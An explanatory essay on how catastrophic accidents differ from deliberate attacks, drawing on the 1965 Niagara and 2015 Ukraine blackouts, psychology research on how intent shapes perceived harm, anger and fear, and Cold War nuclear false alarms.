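# Catastrophic accidents and deliberate attacks: why some risks have no villain, and how that changes the way they are feared

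## What separates an accident from an attack

A catastrophic accident is a disaster that nobody wanted. It can happen because a part fails, a process runs out of control, or many ordinary decisions add up to great harm. In a deliberate attack, someone wanted the damage. Engineers, lawyers and risk researchers all make this distinction, though they don't always define it the same way. It often comes with the claims that people underrate dangers without a villain and that a defence built for one kind of danger fails against the other. Power cuts are a good first example because they look alike from the street whatever the cause.

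### Two blackouts

At 5:16 p.m. on November 9, 1965, a relay at a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River disconnected one of five lines that carried power north towards Toronto. The relay was designed to trip a circuit breaker when the flow on the line passed a set level. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US body that investigated, traced the failure to that level, which Ontario's power company had set in 1963 at about 375 megawatts. This was well below what the line could carry but far above the usual load at the time. By November 1965 the average flow had reached 356 megawatts, and the system's operators did not know about the limit. An ordinary fluctuation then pushed the flow past it. The load shifted to the other four lines, which tripped one after another in about two and a half seconds, and some 1,500 megawatts reversed direction and surged into New York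 State. About 30 million people lost power, some of them for more than half a day. The Commission found no evidence of sabotage. The relay worked as its engineers had set it, but the setting was too low for the load the line carried by 1965.

Breakers also opened in Ukraine on December 23, 2015, but there intruders opened them remotely. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports what staff at three regional power companies told US investigators. The intruders had apparently obtained genuine login details, which they used with ordinary remote-control software. They hit all three companies within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers. They then tried to hinder repairs by wiping computers, ruining communication devices at substations and scheduling the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. CCDCOE's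 *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry by a NATO-affiliated research centre, adds that they flooded a call centre so that customers could not report the outage. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

The Niagara blackout was agentless harm, meaning harm that no person or system intended, produced by a fault, a runaway process or an interaction. The Ukrainian companies faced an adversary, an agent that tries to cause harm and changes its methods in response to defences. Preparing for either requires a threat model, a statement of what could cause harm, by what path, and what a defence must withstand. A threat model for Niagara would list overloads, short circuits and bad settings, with a rough frequency for each, while one for the Ukrainian grid has to include an attacker operating the company's own control room. CISA accordingly advises operators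 to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

Each of these two kinds of model has its own branch of engineering. Safety engineering protects against faults and accidents, which do not react to the protection, while security engineering protects against adversaries, who look for the weakest point. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Introduction to Secure Systems* explains that designers divide a computer system into modules so that an error in one does not spread, but this design assumes that errors are unintentional. That assumption no longer holds once somebody may break in on purpose.

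### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) described the difference in terms of two devils, one Manichaean and one Augustinian, and asked which of them a scientist has to fight. The Manichaeans believed that good and evil were rival powers at war. Augustine, a former Manichaean, taught that evil was only the absence of good.

The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win. He hides his strategy and changes it if his victim begins to see through it. He bluffs like a poker player because, as the mathematician John von Neumann explained in his theory of games, a player who never bluffs becomes predictable and the other side can exploit that. The Augustinian devil is disorder. Understanding it may take everything we have, but it does not then change its behavior to confuse us.

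The blackouts fit the two descriptions fairly well. The Commission, which could call on the FBI and the Defense Department, took until November 15 to find the relay. Finding it half solved the problem, because a corrected setting stays corrected until somebody changes it. In Ukraine, all three companies found a program called BlackEnergy on their networks. A defender might have felt safer after blocking it, but CISA pointed out that the intruders could have used any remote-access program just as well, and nobody had established that BlackEnergy played a part at all.

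Wiener also argued that mistakes matter more against an opponent than against nature. A physicist can repeat an experiment a hundred times and be judged by the one that worked, because nature does not exploit the ninety-nine failures, but a chess player who blunders once against an alert opponent loses the game. A scientist's habits of trust therefore make him easy to fool in war and politics. Wiener was just as worried about the opposite error, in which someone treats nature as a cheat and spends his time "shadow-boxing with ghosts", guarding against tricks that nobody is going to play.

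He also thought the Augustinian view was hard to maintain and turned into a covert Manichaeanism at the slightest disturbance. His example was *Paradise Lost*, where Milton had to give the devil some hope of winning or the war in heaven would have been no contest. The general public, he wrote, cares much more about personal antagonists than about nature as an antagonist. He offered no data for this, and later experiments on intent were the first to test anything like it. The aftermath of the 1965 blackout gives it slight support. According to EBSCO's reference article *Power Failure of 1965*, the blackout, which a relay had caused, left widespread anxiety that sabotage, terrorism or vandalism could paralyse a whole region. That fear had some basis, because the relay had shown how little it took to cause such a failure.

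### What an adversary does to the numbers

Much of safety engineering relies on multiplying the probabilities of independent failures, meaning failures that don't make each other more likely. If a plant has two barriers against a disaster, and each fails independently once in 1,000 occasions, both fail together once in a million occasions.

An adversary can search for the rare case in which both barriers fail. Suppose there are a million possible combinations of circumstances, and exactly one defeats both barriers. Chance produces that combination once in a million tries, on average. An intruder who can test a thousand combinations a second, unnoticed, will find it within 17 minutes, and one who has read the manual may not need to search at all. Safety against an intruder therefore depends on whether such a combination exists and how hard it is to find, rather than on how rarely it occurs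 by chance.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 article by Anderson and Needham, examines flaws in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are. A protocol published in 1982 let one user, Alice, send another, Bob, a secret key. Alice signed the key and then encrypted the signed message so that only Bob could open it. But the signed part did not mention Bob, so a dishonest Bob could open the message, encrypt the signed part again for a third user, Charlie, and pass himself off to Charlie as Alice. Nobody noticed this flaw for twelve years, and a flaw in a protocol that Needham had helped to design lasted seventeen. Both protocols used only a handful of messages, and honest users would have seen nothing wrong. Random noise on the line would almost never have produced the one message that did the damage. The article's title refers to this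 difference between accident and attack. Ordinary programmers work on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by themselves, while designers of security protocols work on Satan's computer, which gives the wrong answer at the worst possible moment.

Multiplying the barriers' failure rates can also underestimate the risk of an accident, when the barriers share a cause of failure. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 occasions, and one in ten of those failures comes from a flood that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 occasions, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. Five independent lines with the same failure rate would all fail together once in a million billion occasions. The five Niagara lines were an extreme case of shared failure because they had the same kind of protection, and each took on the load of the lines that had already failed. The Federal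 Power Commission found that the planners had not anticipated losing all five at once. A defence that relies on independence can therefore fail without an attacker. Engineers can look for a shared cause and remove it, whereas the intruders in Ukraine created one by attacking the breakers and the backup systems together.

Spending on protection is a second example. Suppose there are two plants, each worth 100, and a shield that protects one plant completely. If each plant has a 1% chance a year of a ruinous fault, the expected yearly loss is 1 + 1 = 2, and shielding one plant halves it. If the threat is instead a single attacker who picks one plant a year and destroys it with a probability of 2%, the expected yearly loss is also 2, but shielding one plant doesn't reduce it because the attacker will pick the other.

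| Expected yearly loss | Random faults | Attacker who can see the shields |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 2 | 2 |
| One plant shielded | 1 | 2 |
| Both plants shielded | 0 | 0 |

Each shield reduces the expected loss from faults by 1, but against the attacker the first shield makes no difference and the second reduces the loss by 2. In general, the expected loss from faults is the sum of the expected losses at each site, while the loss from an attacker who chooses freely is the largest loss possible at any one site. A safety engineer can therefore start with the cheapest repair and benefit from each one, while a security engineer who works in the same order may get no benefit until the last gap is closed.

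The example assumes that the attacker sees the shield, does not mind which plant to hit and can switch targets without difficulty. If the shield is hidden and the attacker has to guess, half the attempts land on the protected plant and the expected loss falls to 1. Concealment and bluff, the methods of the Manichaean devil, can therefore help the defender too. They do not help against a fault, and secrecy is a hazard in a plant like the one at Niagara, where the staff did not know their own relay settings.

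### The cases in between

The damage alone often doesn't show whether an event was an accident or an attack. On September 1, 2026, a short circuit at a substation near Cologne put several power lines out of service. Short circuits are everyday faults that relays exist to catch, but police said they were assuming a crime and not a technical defect, according to Associated Press' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026). Explosive devices had turned up the same day at a substation on the other side of the country.

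Many cases fall between accident and attack, even when the facts are known. In November 2025, an outage that Wyoming's authorities want explained cut off about 250,000 homes and businesses, more than the attackers in Ukraine did. Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* that the apparent cause was poor communication during maintenance work. If so, nobody wanted the outage, but somebody may have been negligent, meaning they failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Recklessness goes further, because a reckless person sees the risk and takes it anyway. The operators at Niagara would have been reckless if they had known about the 375-megawatt limit and kept loading the lines to save money. Such harm is still agentless because no one intended it, but there are people to blame, and people respond to rules in a way that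 relays do not. For example, a company that skimps where the inspector is not looking behaves a little like the attacker who moves to the unshielded plant.

Attacks often depend on somebody's mistake. In the surveys of banks and utility meters that Anderson and Needham cite, most security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. One maker of prepaid electricity meters protected the amount of credit on each token but forgot to protect the tariff. This accident let customers commit fraud with tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

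Harm that arises from the interaction of many actors may have no single culprit. It is called structural risk when changing any one actor would not have prevented it. The 1965 blackout does not quite qualify, because a different setting on one relay would have prevented it that evening, but the way it spread comes close. Each step made sense to whoever had planned it. Power stations shut down to save their turbines. Long Island's utility tried to save itself by cutting its link with New York City, but this failed and also cut off power that the city was drawing.

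Wiener noted that just when medicine seems to have beaten a germ, the germ may mutate as if it meant to send the doctors back to the start. The germ has no intentions, but it does adapt to the defence. A vandal who strikes once and goes home intends harm but doesn't adapt. These two marks of an adversary can therefore occur separately, and they matter for different purposes. Whether a danger adapts determines which defence will keep working. Blame depends on whether someone intended the harm, and so, if Wiener was right about the public, does much of the fear.

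People often separate accidents from attacks by intention alone, as do some of the risk categories that AI developers use. The British astronomer Martin Rees paired "terror" and "error" in the subtitle of *Our Final Hour* (2003), a book on threats to humanity's survival, and the philosopher Émile Torres later built a classification on the pair. Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016) distinguishes them entirely by what the agent intends, whatever the consequences, since an error can end civilisation as surely as an act of terror. The scheme treats climate change separately, as an accidental by-product of industrial civilisation. Torres argued that far more people could cause a civilisation-ending catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. Anyone who wants human extinction must wish for everyone else's death and accept their own, which rules out most states and most political terrorists.

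Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, illustrates the risk of accidents by supposing that 500 people each have a button that would destroy the world, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that nobody does so is 0.99 to the 500th power, or about 0.7%, so disaster within the decade is more than 99% likely. But the 1% is invented, and the result depends on it. With a chance of one in 10,000 each, the likelihood of disaster drops to about 5%. The calculation also leaves out persistence, which makes one person who has a button and wants to press it more dangerous than all 500 careful owners together.

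An event can also be part attack and part accident. Torres describes a state that fires what it believes are just enough nuclear missiles to win a war, and unintentionally causes a nuclear winter. A doomsday cult that planned to release a pathogen on a chosen day might let it escape early, so the outbreak would begin as a laboratory accident even though the cult meant to kill.

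## Experiments on how intent changes the judgement of harm

Wiener's claim that the public cares more about personal antagonists than about nature could mean that people think a deliberate act does more damage than an accident of the same size, that they are angrier about it, or that they are more afraid of the next one. Anger and fear can occur separately, as when someone is furious with a vandal but not afraid of him, or worries about an earthquake that makes nobody angry. Psychologists have good evidence that intent raises anger and fairly good evidence that it raises estimates of severity. The evidence on fear is much thinner, and some of it suggests that intent lowers fear.

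### Adding up the same damage

The best-known experiments on how intent affects the perceived severity of harm are in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), by the Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske. In the first, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that his staff would work harder for a share of future profits, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* explains. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who read the deliberate one rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

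Readers who rate the deliberate pay cut as more harmful may be right. An employee whose boss cuts her pay on purpose loses money and also learns something unpleasant about her boss, so she may well suffer more. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2008) gave volunteers electric shocks and found that the same shock hurt more when the volunteers believed that somebody had chosen it for them.

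In the second experiment, 55 people estimated a sum of money, so their answers could be checked. They read about a town with a crippling water shortage, then saw a list of losses flash past on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. The correct total was $2,862. People who believed that nobody had meant to cause the shortage guessed $2,753 on average. People who believed that a man had diverted the river on purpose guessed $5,120, almost 80% too much. Hurt feelings can't explain this, because $600 worth of crops costs $600 whoever took the water. A reasonable worry that the man might do it again can't explain it either, since the question was about losses that had already happened.

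Ames and Fiske also paid people for accuracy, and the overestimate persisted. They then gave participants two boxes, one for the sum of the losses and one for punitive damages, the extra amount that a court may add as punishment. Participants still inflated the losses, even though anyone who merely wanted the man to pay could have put a large figure in the second box. The Association for Psychological Science points out that this casts doubt on the law's assumption that jurors can estimate the cost of repairing a harm without letting their view of the culprit affect the figure.

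The people who guessed $2,753 were only about 4% too low. This experiment therefore supports the idea that people overestimate harm when there is a villain, not that they underestimate it when there isn't one. If people judge accidents about right and exaggerate attacks, the policy remedy is to reduce alarm about attacks.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from intent, because the two accounts of the river experiment describe different comparison groups. The Association for Psychological Science describes a natural drought, while Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. Only the accidental diversion would isolate the man's intention, since a drought removes the man as well. In *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (2014), Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin report four experiments in which people judged the same bad outcome, such as a number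 of birds killed by oil, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Oil spills are usually accidents, so part of what looks like an effect of malice may come from a person having caused the harm, whether or not they meant to.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the difference. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* asked judges, attorneys and a control group to rate the severity of accidental and deliberate harms from 1 to 9, with an equivalent range of injuries in each category. Every group rated the deliberate harms as more severe. The judges and attorneys rated deliberate harm about the same as the control group did but rated accidental harm lower, so their gap was wider. This is closer to underrating accidents than to overrating deliberate harm, although a severity scale has no correct answers to check the ratings against.

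Bad intentions may also change judgements of harm more than good ones do. In an experiment from *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants rated the harm done when somebody borrowed from another group's culture. The average rating was 2.99 when they had no information about intent, 4.49 when the intent was bad, and 2.32 when it was good.

Intent can even change what people believe about the victim. Scientific American describes experiments by another group, at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, about a patient called Ann who was in a persistent vegetative state. Participants read that a nurse had cut off Ann's food supply either on purpose or by accident. Those who read the deliberate version thought Ann had more mental capacity. In versions where Ann was a robot or a corpse, participants still thought she was more aware if someone had mistreated her. People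 seem to have first judged that she was wronged, and then inferred that she had a mind capable of suffering.

### The wish to blame

Ames and Fiske thought that people exaggerate intended harm because they want to blame someone and are trying to justify it. They tested this with mediation analysis, a statistical method for examining whether one variable affects an outcome through another. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* reports that the effect was "fully mediated by blame motivation". Once the analysis accounted for how much participants wanted to blame the man, whether he had acted on purpose no longer helped predict their estimates.

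This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenters randomly assigned intent but not the desire to blame. Someone who already thinks the damage is enormous may want to blame the culprit more, which would produce much the same statistics. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015) itself raises a measurement problem as well. Researchers usually infer the desire to blame from how blameworthy participants say someone is, but participants can think that someone deserves blame without wanting to blame them.

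The experiments in the new paper used methods from research on animals, which can't be asked what they want, so experimenters watch what they choose and how hard they work for it. In one experiment, participants could choose between blaming, condemning and punishing and other appealing tasks. They chose blaming more often after an intentional harm than after an unintentional one. A second experiment measured how much effort participants put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept going.

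In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) reran one online experiment from each of 26 papers in a leading journal, including the 2015 paper. They picked its experiment at random and repeated it with 723 people, compared with 201 in the original. The new effect differed significantly from the original one (p = 0.034), and its size can be roughly estimated from the published figures. The team chose sample sizes that would give a 90% chance of detecting two-thirds of the original effect, so a sample of 723 implies an original effect of about 0.36 standard deviations. For the difference to be significant at that level, the new effect must have been close to zero.

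Before the replications, 162 social scientists traded bets on which results would hold up, and they placed this one among the twelve least likely. Only four of those twelve were replicated. Holzmeister and colleagues stress that the failure concerns a single result, and they did not retest the 2013 river experiment. But that experiment had only 55 participants, so it would be unwise to assume that its 80% overestimate holds generally.

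Besides blame, another possible explanation is that people believe something affects you more if somebody chose it for you. In *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher asked people to predict how strongly others would react to a video. Participants expected a stronger reaction if they had picked the video themselves than if a computer had picked it at random. They expected this for pleasant videos as well as nasty ones, and blame would not explain the result for pleasant videos. The belief that chosen things affect people more could account for the result about the chief executive's employees, but it would not explain why anyone gets a sum wrong.

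The evidence on anger and blame themselves is much more robust. In an experiment reported in *Moral contamination*, participants judged someone who had knocked a child to the ground and broken the child's arm. For the same injury, average blame was 6.64 if the act was deliberate and 0.88 if it was an accident. The gap is about five standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large.

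Punishment follows a similar pattern. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants' support for punishment averaged 54.5 when someone deliberately hurt a person, 37.1 when someone deliberately attacked an object, and 21.4 when someone accidentally hurt a person. The amount of damage is unlikely to explain why participants were more willing to punish an attack on an object than an accidental injury to a person.

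The review *Partisan Animosity as Blame* reports that people across cultures blame deliberate wrongs more than accidents, even accidents with severe consequences. It also reports that people blame someone for an accident if they think that person should have foreseen it. People can therefore be angry at a company whose neglected relays cause a blackout, even though it didn't intend one. Participants in these experiments knew who had done what. After a real disaster, people may have to guess who was responsible, and their guess can determine how angry they become.

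### Climate change and the missing villain

Several years before these experiments, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a broader argument in a newspaper essay, *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006). He asked why Americans spent billions of dollars on preventing terrorism and essentially nothing on preventing climate change. His first reason was that global warming "lacks a mustache", meaning that it has no villain. He argued that humans are social animals whose survival has depended on working out what others know, want and plan, so our brains are far more alert to intentions than to processes. Anthrax killed roughly nobody in a normal year, while influenza killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people. Gilbert thought that people worried more about anthrax because someone might send it on purpose.

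He gave three other reasons. Climate change doesn't offend anyone's sense of decency, as the misdeed in his title does for some people. It threatens the future, while the brain is best at responding to immediate danger. It also happens too slowly for people to notice. He pointed out that Los Angeles drivers had put up with traffic that thickened over decades, though the same change would have caused an uproar if it had happened in a day.

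The essay is lively but contains no experiment. On *Magic by Numbers* (2006), the Random House blog where he reposted it, Gilbert recalled that the answers came quickly once somebody asked him the question. Terrorism and climate change, his main comparison, differ in all four respects at once, so if people do react more strongly to terrorism, the comparison can't show whether the villain or the suddenness is responsible.

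Later surveys also undermine the premise that people don't worry about climate change. *Climate Change Still Seen as the Top Global Threat* (2019) reports a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 26 countries which of several dangers were major threats to their country. Climate change came first in 13 countries and the militant group Islamic State in eight. In the United States, the country Gilbert was writing about, cyberattacks from abroad came first, which fits his theory better. People can call something a major threat without giving anything up to prevent it, and Gilbert was also complaining about money. But his theory starts with what alarms the brain, and people in half of these countries most often named a danger without a villain.

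Covid-19 also challenges a strong version of the argument. In early 2020 governments closed schools and borders because of a virus, which has no intentions, and many people were afraid to go near their neighbours. The disease was sudden and immediate, so the response fits Gilbert's last two reasons quite well. This suggests that those two reasons can produce alarm without intent, the first.

Much like Gilbert, Ames and Fiske argued that policymakers sometimes spend too much on murder and terrorism, compared with global warming and malnutrition, because harm seems greater when it is intended. This is plausible, but their participants estimated damages and did not set budgets. Governments also have a reason to spend more on countering attacks than past damage would justify, because an adversary, unlike a drought, may adapt. Some of the extra spending on terrorism could therefore be sensible,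 though an experiment on adding up past losses can't measure how much.

### Dread without an enemy

The largest body of research on fear began with the question of why the public disagreed so sharply with experts about technology. In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists in Oregon, started asking people to rate long lists of hazards. They called the approach psychometric because it measured people's impressions. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarises the results, including several groups' rankings of 30 activities and technologies from the riskiest (1) to the least risky (30).

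| | League of Women Voters | College students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power as a greater risk than handguns, even though meltdowns are accidental and people use handguns to kill each other deliberately. Both groups feared what might happen in an exceptionally bad year. When the researchers asked them to estimate deaths in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 hazards. Experts' rankings, by contrast, stayed close to the statistics on annual deaths.

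To find out why the public ranked the hazards as it did, the researchers had people rate each hazard on several scales. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) used nine, including whether people took on the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. A later study used 18 scales and 81 hazards. The researchers averaged the answers to make a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale.

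They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding out whether many columns measure just a few things. If the hazards people call uncontrollable are nearly always the ones they also call catastrophic, the two columns contain much the same information, and a single number can replace both. The analysis finds the smallest set of such numbers, called factors, that reproduces most of the pattern. The researchers name the factors themselves, based on which scales go together.

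Two factors explained most of the variation in how people judged hazards. The first, which Slovic called dread risk, combined a lack of control, a feeling of dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, an unfair division of risks and benefits, and involuntary exposure. The second, unknown risk, covered hazards that people couldn't observe, that were new, that science didn't understand well or that caused harm after a delay. Bicycles scored low on both factors. Microwave ovens, still fairly new at the time, scored low on dread risk but high on unknown risk, and genetic engineering scored high on both.

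Dread was the better predictor of what people wanted done about a hazard. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power had similar scores near the top, although only the weapons are designed to kill people.

This is strong evidence that people can intensely fear a danger that has no villain. It is weaker evidence on whether adding a villain would make the fear worse, because the scales did not measure whether people thought anyone meant the harm. An attack often feels uncontrollable, and the victims never agreed to it, so intent might raise fear by raising dread. If so, an accident with the same features should frighten people about as much. The two factors may also be less useful for explaining any one person's fears, because averages hide disagreement. Lennart Sjöberg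 argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the model accounts for no more than about a quarter of the variation among individuals. He found that it explained more when it included whether people thought a technology interfered with nature, which is a moral objection of a sort but does not require an enemy.

Anger may even reduce fear. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2003) describe an experiment with 973 Americans in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They prompted some participants to think about what made them afraid about the attacks and others about what made them angry. The frightened group then gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions than the angry group. Since intent reliably makes people angry, an attack with an obvious villain could leave some people less afraid than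 an accident would.

The best-known estimate of how many deaths fear can cause also comes from the September 11 attacks. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) found that Americans flew less after the attacks and drove more on interstate highways. In each of the next 12 months, there were more fatal crashes than the average for previous years. Driving is far more dangerous than flying the same distance, and he estimated that about 1,500 people died on the road because they were trying to avoid the fate of the passengers on the four hijacked planes. If the estimate is right, avoiding flights led to several times as many deaths as there were people aboard those planes.

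The number depends on the assumption that people who stopped flying account for the extra crashes. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su et al., 2009) found that the increase in deaths was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no increase in road traffic or fatal crashes.

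Even if fear of flying caused all 1,500 deaths, they would not show that the hijackers' intentions caused the fear. Gigerenzer's explanation doesn't require intent. He defined a dread risk as an unlikely event that kills many people at once, which would also cover a crash caused by a faulty rudder. The right comparison would be a year in which four airliners crashed by accident on the same morning, but there has been no such year.

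The closest available comparison may be the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which was triggered by an earthquake and tsunami. Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell and colleagues (2019) estimated that people in 21 large cities used less heating as a result, leading to at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. The reaction to a disaster that nobody intended therefore also seems to have killed people, though through a government's decision, whereas the deaths in Gigerenzer's case resulted from individual travellers' choices.

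### Outrage at algorithms, fear of robots

Software that discriminates provides a fairly clean test of how a missing motive affects anger. A manager who turns down women may be prejudiced, whereas a program that does so has usually picked up a pattern from old data. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022), reports eight studies in which either a person or an algorithm had discriminated against women in hiring. The participants included technology workers and a sample chosen to resemble the general population. People were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible, because they were less likely to think it had a prejudiced motive.

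They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. That is a practical problem for the women who didn't get the job, since a biased program can reject far more applicants than a biased manager. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when their employees did. Bigman and colleagues mainly measured outrage and blame, so their results don't show that people thought the discrimination was less harmful or were less afraid of being its next victim.

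Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested how headlines affect concern about AI in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they were still more concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is only indirect evidence that fear of AI doesn't need a villain, such as a machine that turns on humanity, because misinformation often has a human author and a catastrophe could be an accident. Participants may also have thought the immediate harms more likely.

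Experiments on robots help show what makes machines frightening. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2012), in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies*, described a supercomputer in different ways and asked people how unnerving they found it. People were more unnerved by a computer that could feel than by one that could plan and act by itself, which is hard to explain if they feared what the machine might be planning. Jakub Złotowski and colleagues (2017), in *Can We Control It?*, showed people a video of robots and told some of them that the robots could disregard human commands. Those participants saw the robots as a greater threat to human jobs and safety, and were more opposed to research on them. The description presented the robots as harder to control, which contributes to dread, but did not suggest that they wanted to hurt anyone.

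## Nuclear false alarms, 1979 to 1983: a fault mistaken for an enemy

Participants in the experiments on intent usually knew whether somebody had meant the harm, but officers who watch for a nuclear attack have to work that out quickly for themselves. A missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and less from a submarine near the coast. Between 1979 and 1983, faults several times caused American and Soviet warning systems to falsely report an attack.

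*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the American system worked. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself, so officers had two sightings that relied on different physics. The data went to NORAD, the US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. If something looked suspicious, duty officers at these command posts held a conference call. A second kind of call brought in senior commanders. A third kind, which nobody had convened by October 1980, would have brought in the president.

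### Test data on a live screen

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. The missiles were part of a test scenario that had got into the live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, reports that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedure for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something odd. They also received data directly from some of the sensors, and none of the satellites or radars had detected a launch, though they were working normally. Officers declared the alarm false in under six minutes.

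At least ten fighters took off anyway, as did President Carter's airborne command post, without him aboard. Crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher level of alert.

Newspapers reported that someone had caused the alarm by loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software for testing NORAD's new computers had instead somehow transferred its simulated attack to the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked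 for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

### The chip that wrote 2s

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC's officers phoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), where the screens showed nothing. They still sent bomber crews to start their engines in case the aircraft had to escape. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screen twelve minutes after the first false display, and that the screen shortly afterwards showed 220 missiles that had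 supposedly already landed.

The fault was in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the false missile counts they were sending, because their own screens received data by another route and they had no display of the outgoing messages.

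Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had disbelieved the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Its crew were following the procedure for a conference call that the Pentagon's duty officer had convened to end the incident.

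Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which set off a second false warning of missiles. SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed a program to catch a repeat, but it failed to stop the second alarm.

Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no missiles. This probably happened on June 3, 1980. The National Security Archive's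 2012 account puts the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, which fits the hour better. If Gates remembered the story correctly, the duty officers' doubts took a long time to reach Brzezinski, who would have advised the president.

### Five missiles from Montana

The Soviet alarm was harder to check, because this time the mistake began with a satellite. On the night of September 26, 1983, a computer near Moscow reported a missile launch from an air force base in Montana, then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported a false alarm. Investigators later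 found that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off cloud tops, which the program had mistaken for missile launches.

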